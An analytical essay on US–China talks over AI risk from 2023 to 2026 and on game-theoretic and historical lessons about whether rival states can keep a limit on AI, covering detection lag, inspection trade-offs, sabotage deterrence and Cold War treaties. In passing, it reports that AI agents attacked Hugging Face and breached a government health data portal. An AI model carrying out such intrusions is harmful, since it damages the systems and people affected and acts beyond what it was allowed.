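The two governments have discussed AI risks for three years, first under President Biden and then under Trump. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The May and September meetings together led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

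| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI | Whose account | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | With more than 20 other countries, that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that governments should cooperate on its risks | A joint declaration | Any binding duty |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate American and Chinese statements | A joint statement |
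| Lima, November 2024 | That humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Any means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Better communication on AI risks, which the September summit took further | Ng's summary of both summits | An incident channel, which came in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Both governments | A definition of an incident |
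| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI, human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | China for the first, Bessent and Trump for the other two | A joint text, and details of the guardrails |

None of these agreements limits how fast or how far either country may develop AI.

The two governments were already arguing over chips in Geneva, at their first official talks devoted to AI. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. They did not hold a second session before Biden left office. In Lima, Biden and Xi reached a much narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It probably required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to let AI make that decision.

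In September 2026, the two governments described the Washington summit differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said that both leaders had agreed on the new name for AI (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel, but said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports. The difference over the name is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

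The incident channel also needs rules that the summit did not set. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country could be one such incident.

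Experts expected the next round of the dialogue to take place around the Shenzhen summit. The accounts of the summit by CNA and The Straits Times describe the leaders' talks but mention no session of the dialogue. Guo told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

In China's account of Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

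Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These promises differ, since a drone that chose and attacked a single target by itself would break the first but might not break the second. VOA notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

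A precise version could require a person in every decision, which would slow both armed forces down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The two governments may therefore find it harder to agree on a text than on the principle.

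Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would cover, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January will also take up their attention there. Han Lin of the consultancy The Asia Group told CNN that American clients who want something from Beijing should treat the summit as the last chance before politics changes in the new year.

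### A ceiling or a beginning

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

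Bessent's account of Shenzhen supports McGuire. He separated the AI race, in which the United States "must stay ahead", from the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". The administration could make such an agreement because it did not think it would reduce the American lead. Bessent also blamed Chinese models for "any" AI-based attack and said the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Yet agents from OpenAI, an American company, had attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal. Blaming the other side's AI gives both Washington and Beijing a reason to race harder.

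Other specialists see a possible start to cooperation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA before Shenzhen that she expected no major breakthrough, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them within its own system. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new dialogue would matter more in the long term than the tariff truce.

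The record partly supports each view. The Geneva talks had no second session, but Trump and Xi discussed AI at successive summits in 2026 and kept talking despite the new chip rule. The subjects have also broadened, from nuclear weapons to accidents and military decisions in general. But the agreements have not become firmer. Both governments confirmed the 2024 nuclear statement, while the evidence for the wider military understanding of 2026 is Bessent's description.

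These agreements cannot show that either government is willing to slow down, because two governments determined to race could have made all of them. The incident channel may provide better evidence. According to Triolo, it will work only if both governments require their AI companies to report serious failures. Making that a legal duty would be a real change of policy for Trump, who has preferred voluntary standards.

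## How a limit can hold between rivals who do not trust each other

If Trump and Xi signed a promise to slow AI down, no court or police force could make either of them keep it, and each would know that the other might later gain by breaking it. This commitment problem can prevent an agreement even when both governments want one.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A deal to leave each other alone would suit them both. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can believe the other's promise, because each knows the other would shoot him in the back given the chance.

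In Fearon's account, the two gunslingers know each other's motives perfectly, and one of them still has a reason to break the deal. Summits and hotlines that help leaders understand each other would not remove that reason, though they could help much more in an assurance game. Fearon thinks it farfetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. But Washington and Beijing also have to guess at each other's preferences, which is why the government in the earlier payoff example needed so much confidence before it would hold back.

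Fearon describes a second version, in which a state that is growing stronger would like to promise its weakening rival that it will not exploit its future strength. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states know this promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would not have been worth proposing because nobody could have held a stronger Russia to it.

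Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that both versions depend on large, rapid shifts in power. A deal fails if the shift from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both states care about the distant future. By Powell's formula, the declining state prefers war if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A smaller rise leaves room for a deal.

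AI could shift power by that much. A country on the verge of superintelligence could not credibly promise to share the benefits or to leave its rival's government alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues from Fearon's theory that this inability creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon mentions a remedy, which is for a rising state to give away some of its new strength, as European powers that gained territory sometimes did by letting their rivals gain some too. The AI equivalent might be for the leading country to give the follower access to chips or models, but American export controls do the opposite.

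### How repetition can replace trust

A government that has agreed to limit AI has to decide repeatedly whether to keep to the limit. If it cheats, its rival can start racing again. The prospect of losing the agreement may be enough to keep both sides honest, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would do better by cheating if it had to choose only once.

Suppose that two governments agree to show restraint, and that each will race permanently once it finds the other racing. As before, a government gets R in every month of mutual restraint, T in every month it races undetected and P in every month of mutual racing. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. Let k be the detection lag, the number of months between the start of a violation and its discovery.

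1. A government that keeps the agreement gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
2. A government that cheats gets T for k months and P from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k.
4. Rearranged, the condition is

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

On the right-hand side, T − R is what a cheat gains each month until its rival finds out, and T − P is how much its monthly payoff falls after that. The threat to resume racing is believable because a government whose rival is racing does better by racing too than by holding back alone.

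The prisoner's dilemma in the payoff example had T = 90, R = 55 and P = 48. If these are monthly payoffs, the right-hand side is 35/42, or 0.83. A government with a δ of 0.98 values a payoff a year away at 78% of its present worth, and it will keep the agreement as long as the lag is no more than about nine months. A government with a δ of 0.95, which could be led by someone who thinks mainly about the next election, values that payoff at only 54%, so inspectors would have to be faster and keep the lag to about three and a half months.

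A government's fear of AI matters at least as much as its patience. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if one side races and 40% if both do, instead of 10% and 20%. T then falls to 70 and P to 36, and the tolerable lag rises to about 40 months at a δ of 0.98 and 16 months at 0.95. A government barely out of deadlock can tolerate almost no lag, because it gains so little from the agreement. Inspections good enough to restrain a frightened government may therefore fail to restrain a complacent one, and new evidence of danger could make an agreement safer even if inspections don't improve.

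The lag must also include the time the other side takes to respond. If inspectors need three months to find a violation, the government two more to decide what to do and its companies another four to get back to full speed, the cheat races alone for nine months. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations, because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A rival that expected this might cheat even if it were sure to be caught. A more optimistic analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, finds that adversaries can agree on arms control even when relations are tense, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

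False alarms limit how harsh the response to a reported violation can be. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 2% of months and any report ends the agreement for good, two honest governments have only a 62% chance of still having an agreement after two years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on checking limits on AI, recommends consequences that increase gradually, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Milder penalties do less damage after a mistake but deter cheating less, so they require faster detection.

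### When cheating could win outright

Repetition works only if the cheated side can still retaliate. Fearon says that no amount of repetition would help his gunslingers, because the one who trusts the other may end up dead. Similarly, if a few months of secret work could produce an AI system that disarmed the other country, the threat to resume racing would deter nobody, and the cheat would get T for ever. Patience would make matters worse, because a government that cares about the distant future has more reason to want 90 a month for ever instead of 55.

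A limit can therefore hold only if

detection lag + response time < time needed to reach a decisive advantage.

If cheating took two months to detect and another three to respond to, an agreement would be safe against a cheat that needed a year to win outright, but useless against one that needed four months. Each government acts on its own estimate of how long winning would take, so an agreement can also fail because one side wrongly believes four months would be enough.

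Nobody knows the time exactly, but a potential cheat can be deterred without being certain of failure. Let p be the chance that it would reach a decisive advantage before its rival could respond. For a government patient enough to ignore the few months before discovery, cheating is worth pT + (1 − p)P a month. Restraint is then the better choice if p is below 17% with the original payoffs, or below 56% with the more dangerous ones.

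The case that AI could offer a decisive advantage rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power through new weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists their candidates for these weapons, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, advanced drones and better missile defences. Drones and missile defences need factories and testing, which would give a rival months or years to notice. A cyberattack needs neither, so it is the most worrying of these for anyone designing an agreement.

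The record so far gives some reason to doubt that a lead of a few months is decisive. By Epoch AI's measure, American models stayed months ahead of Chinese ones from 2023 to 2025, and the United States did not gain the power to disarm China. But those models were much weaker than superintelligence, and they came before AI began to do much of the work of improving AI. That change could make a lead of the same length a far larger gap in ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. If that can happen, and the system can be used as a weapon at once, inspectors who take weeks to find a violation would be too slow.

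Fearon doubts that the gunslinger's reasoning has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he finds no sign that they thought this ruled out every settlement, and they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer deals that both sides would keep. This is mildly encouraging, though the leaders of 1914 understood their weapons far better than anyone understands superintelligence.

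The terms of an agreement can also affect how long a country that cheats would need to reach superintelligence. If both countries stop well short of it, a cheater has further to go than if they stop just before it. A limit on computing power will not preserve that distance indefinitely, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same chips. Daley warns that a training run within the limit might eventually produce what the limit was supposed to prevent. The two governments would then have to lower the limit from time to time, and they could disagree about each revision.

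### Why rivals refuse inspection

Fast detection could do much to help a limit hold between rivals, but states seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They think states refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help the other side win a war or an arms race.

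In their model, one state might arm itself and the other wants to be sure that it does not. Any deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** Inspectors must have a high enough chance of catching a violation to make cheating a bad bet. This sets a minimum level of access, which rises with the benefit of cheating and the speed at which a cheat could arm.
- **Security.** The inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum level of access.

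A deal is possible only if one state can check the other's compliance without the other having to reveal too much. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough, and neither side needs to admit inspectors. If they aren't, and the access needed would expose too much, there is no deal, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm. They find this trade-off between verification and security in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

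One of their results is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, even if a cheat could quickly gain a decisive weapon and the other side could respond only slowly. If inspectors noticed a violation immediately, the honest state would face the same threat, with the same slow response, as it would have faced without a deal. Signing would leave it no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of arming until one of them cheated.

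But if one state cheats, the honest state must be as ready to respond as it would have been without a deal. That is harder to guarantee for AI, because the honest state has also stopped racing under a mutual limit. If its researchers have moved to other work and its companies have cancelled their chip orders, it starts its response from further behind. Keeping the chips and researchers ready would solve that problem, but it would also let either side cheat sooner.

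How much inspections reveal depends on the technology and the country. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. Daley draws on it to contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre falls somewhere between the two. Its size and electricity use make it hard to hide, but the same chips may serve online retail, scientific research and intelligence work. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

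The trade-off is probably worse for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, because foreigners know less about it to begin with, so inspectors can discover more. AI Frontiers adds that American companies have been lax about security and that Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. Washington may therefore need intrusive inspections to learn what Beijing can find out from American newspapers and poorly guarded laboratories. Chinese developers that publish their models reduce this imbalance somewhat, since anyone can study those models, but outsiders still can't study the ones that companies keep private.

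Daley thinks these difficulties can make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand closer inspection, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the AI tools that find violations in the data can also find secrets. Daley wants inspection systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors take away. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

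He also thinks no inspection system would help if a large enough lead in AI were lasting and decisive, because the country in front would not want to warn its rival of what it was doing. An agreement is more likely while neither side is sure that a lead would last. Someone who wants a deal should therefore be wary of policies meant to make the American lead permanent.

### Small stages

An agreement can begin with limits so small that cheating would gain little. If each side first slows down by one month, a side that cheats gains about a month and loses the prospect of every later stage. Each stage that both sides complete also gives them practice in checking each other's compliance and responding to violations before the stakes rise.

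A model by Fearon, which Powell examines and modifies, suggests when a limit between such rivals should hold. In it, two states bargain over territory that is a source of military power, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon found that the bargaining stays peaceful as long as small concessions produce only small changes in each side's chance of winning a war. Powell shows that it can break down if one concession includes something like a mountain pass, which suddenly changes the military balance. In his modified version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

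Under an AI agreement, most increases in computing power might change the balance between the two countries only slightly, until one increase allowed AI systems to take over AI research. Moving in small stages would be safe until then, but the stage that crossed that threshold would be dangerous. Neither government knows where the threshold is, so both would want close inspection in place well before they thought they needed it.

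Coe and Vaynman argue that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of 100 warheads than under a ban, because a few secret warheads matter much less to a rival that already has 100. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement might be more stable if it let both countries build strong cyber defences. A country that cheated and built a somewhat better model would then have less chance of disarming its rival.

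### Laws and outside guarantors

Domestic law can make cheating slower and more conspicuous, though it cannot force a government to keep its word to a foreign rival. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so ratification would show that support for it went beyond one president. In Daley's proposed system, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A government that wanted to cheat would have to change the law openly or persuade many people to break it, any of whom might reveal the cheating.

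By Fearon's reasoning, such obligations are more convincing than a vague communiqué, because a government planning to cheat would readily sign a communiqué but would not want thousands of engineers under a legal duty to keep honest records. But US presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, and ratification would be weaker evidence of commitment in Beijing than in Washington because China's legislature does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. Beijing could give stronger evidence through the rules it imposes on Chinese companies, since it has shown that it can enforce such rules.

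Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network. A coming change of US president could therefore help the US and China reach an agreement, or it could make Chinese officials doubt that the next administration would keep it.

An outside body could take over the inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that this in principle removes the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors who work for neither side can report only whether a country is complying. But both sides must trust the inspectors to report violations honestly and to keep out spies. Chinese officials would certainly remember that the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

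Inspectors still cannot punish a violator, but the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could, by cutting off its supplies. That makes them the nearest thing to Fearon's sheriff. But the most important of them, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, have close security ties to Washington, so China would expect them to punish a Chinese violation more readily than an American one. The punishment would also work slowly, because a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has.

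### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states stop a cheating rival before it wins instead of punishing it afterwards. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the executive behind the "AI War" advertisement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those fail, go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Since every state expects this, none should try.

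The threat of sabotage guards against a rival's decisive advantage better than a threat to resume racing does. A country that is months behind cannot catch up in time, but it may still be able to wreck a power supply or corrupt a training run. Sabotage also doesn't need the other side's consent, so it could in principle restrain even a government in deadlock. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the task is to turn that temptation into stable deterrence.

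Stable deterrence would need some cooperation. As AI Frontiers summarises the plan, rivals would communicate, verify each other's activities and build data centres in remote areas where an attack would not kill civilians. They would also have to watch each other closely enough to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary activity.

AI Frontiers doubts that rivals could reliably track each other's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by succeeding with far less computing power than American companies were using. Progress might also be too fast, or spread across too many laboratories, for intelligence agencies to follow. Spying to learn how close a rival is to superintelligence looks much like spying to steal its methods, so closer monitoring can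 make relations worse.

Misjudging a rival's AI progress in either direction could be disastrous. If Washington saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistook it for a race to superintelligence, it might attack for no reason. If it missed a real breakthrough, it might never get another chance to respond, and a government that thinks this would mean permanent defeat will accept many false alarms. Each side would also know that the other was deciding whether to attack, and might strike first because it expected an attack.

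*Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic to deterrence but doubts that it could stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a time. If those projects became well protected against hacking and other covert sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and a government would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting it continue. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a nuclear attack is hard to miss and invites retaliation that nobody can prevent, whereas a saboteur has to find the right project in time and then succeed in disrupting it.

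The threat of attack would be less dangerous alongside an agreement than in place of one. Under an agreed limit, a state could ask to inspect a suspicious data centre before deciding whether to attack it, and a country with nothing to hide would have a strong reason to agree. But the inspections that prove compliance would also show a would-be saboteur where to strike, which would make Coe and Vaynman's trade-off more severe.

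## What past agreements between rivals show

Washington and Moscow made several agreements during the Cold War that faced the same commitment problem as a limit on AI, and some failed badly. The same four questions apply to each agreement: what each side promised, whether the other side could detect a breach, what a cheater would gain, and what happened.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

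The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best historical case for the objection that one side will race regardless. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme on its own in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a ban on developing, producing or keeping such weapons. The ban took effect in March 1975.

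Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, some run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. It was by far the largest such programme any nation had undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

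Other governments had little chance of proving a breach. A British draft of the convention provided for on-site inspection and banned research, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Any country with a large drug industry also has much of what a weapons programme needs. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Washington suspicious, but Moscow blamed tainted meat and other governments could not go and check. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the ban took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

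The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to shut it down as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners into the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote. Western governments had more success with the Biopreparat sites, gaining access by helping to pay for their conversion to civilian work.

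The Soviet Union gained little from all this because its bombers could not deliver the weapons to the continental United States outside Alaska, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal. Washington could therefore be deceived for 14 years without suffering a decisive defeat, but a country deceived about superintelligence might suffer one after only 14 months.

The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme two years after the United States gave up its own, which weakens the hope that American restraint would reassure a rival. But from late 1969 the FBI and the US Army, as part of a disinformation campaign, used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was secretly continuing. They stopped in mid-1971, only months before the Soviet decision. If Soviet leaders believed the story, distrust might explain the expansion.

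Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the campaign made no difference. He also notes that the Central Committee documents he obtained never mention the campaign, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of why the committee acted in 1971. Better evidence is that Soviet intelligence searched for an American programme for two decades without finding one, and the Soviet programme continued anyway. The Soviet leadership probably wanted these weapons whatever the United States did.

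### Missiles with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required much more and included inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and never to build more. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the INF Treaty through on-site inspections. By June 1994, American inspectors had carried out 749 inspections and their Soviet and Russian counterparts 554, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Up to 30 inspectors also lived outside a missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the plant. The inspections continued through the collapse of the Soviet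 Union.

The treaty's inspection rights expired as scheduled in May 2001. Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, according to the US Director of National Intelligence, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia exploited a gap in the rules by first firing the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance, which was also allowed. Together, the two sets of tests helped Russia develop the mobile, longer-range missile that the treaty banned.

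Russia cheated on the INF Treaty after inspections ended, but the timing doesn't prove that it cheated because the inspectors had left. Russia also had a new motive. From the mid-2000s it complained that neighbours such as China could build missiles that Russia could not build under the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Inspectors at old missile sites might not have found the new missile anyway.

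The American response was slow. US intelligence had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, but the administration did not raise it with Moscow until 2013 or accuse Russia publicly until July 2014. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the charge throughout and accused the United States of installing launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles. Washington could wait because the violation mattered so little. Jim Mattis, soon to become US defence secretary, told the Senate in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

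### A pause in nuclear testing

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the moratorium began. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did the same while they negotiated a permanent ban. All three countries rushed through a last series of tests before the moratorium began.

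Each side's promise became less clear over time. In 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until somebody else did, as *Time* reported. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to test again but would announce it first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). He added that American laboratories would continue weapons research and experiments. So for most of its duration, the moratorium rested on a conditional Soviet promise and an American promise of advance notice. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, so Moscow could claim that somebody else had already resumed.

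Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but small underground ones were harder to tell apart from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. According to Time's *The Atom*, American scientists then reanalysed one of their own underground tests and concluded that they could not reliably detect anything below about 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Montford say this estimate was too pessimistic, but it helped American opponents of a test ban.

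The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. A long series of tests takes months to organise, so it must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as they and Britain had conducted in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958, so the moratorium may have postponed more tests than it prevented.

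The talks on a permanent ban on nuclear tests failed over inspections. American officials first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman think this kind of fear prevents most arms control. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests but banned those in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each country could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory.

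### China's record

Americans who say that China breaks its promises often cite a joint pledge that Xi Jinping and President Obama made in the White House Rose Garden on 25 September 2015. They said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

Xi was under pressure to agree. The United States had indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014 for hacking, and in the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions that would have overshadowed his visit, according to *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai. China also had a lot to give up. An independent commission estimated that intellectual property theft of all kinds cost the United States more than $300 billion a year and attributed 50% to 80% of the theft to China, though such losses are hard to measure.

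The best data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed worked from China or in China's interest, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016. The number of networks in which these groups were active fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made the pledge, so the pledge does not fully explain it. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) suggests that Xi was already bringing the army's hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for themselves, and that American disclosures helped him do it. He may have promised Obama something he wanted anyway. After the pledge, FireEye still saw 13 groups breaking into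 companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, and it could see only part of what was happening.

American officials later disagreed about whether China had kept its pledge. In March 2018 the Trump administration published a report that listed breaches without giving specifics, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. In July the State Department said only that it was monitoring China's adherence. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to The Himalayan Times' *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018).

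The pledge's wording made the dispute hard to settle. A government can say it did not "knowingly" support a hacker, and a theft from a company that makes both civilian and military products may count as ordinary spying, which the pledge allowed. The pledge might not cover a Chinese company that distils an American model through paid accounts.

Segal and Laskai give two possible explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and may have just moved the work from clumsy army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the pledge while relations were good and dropped it when American tariffs and technology restrictions left it with little to lose. The evidence fits both explanations. If the second is right, China's compliance with a limit on AI would depend partly on what the United States did about trade and chips,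 even if the agreement mentioned neither.

Xi also said that day that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building artificial islands. By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns there, and in 2018 American media reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the islands. Chinese officials call these weapons defensive and blame American naval patrols. Xi had stated an intention, without defining militarisation or asking for anything in return, so in a narrow sense he had little to breach. But most listeners would not have expected missiles, so it is fair to trust such statements less. China had rejected an actual freeze on island-building the year before Xi's statement.

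The record on ozone is more encouraging. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, required China to stop producing CFC-11, a cheap gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas.

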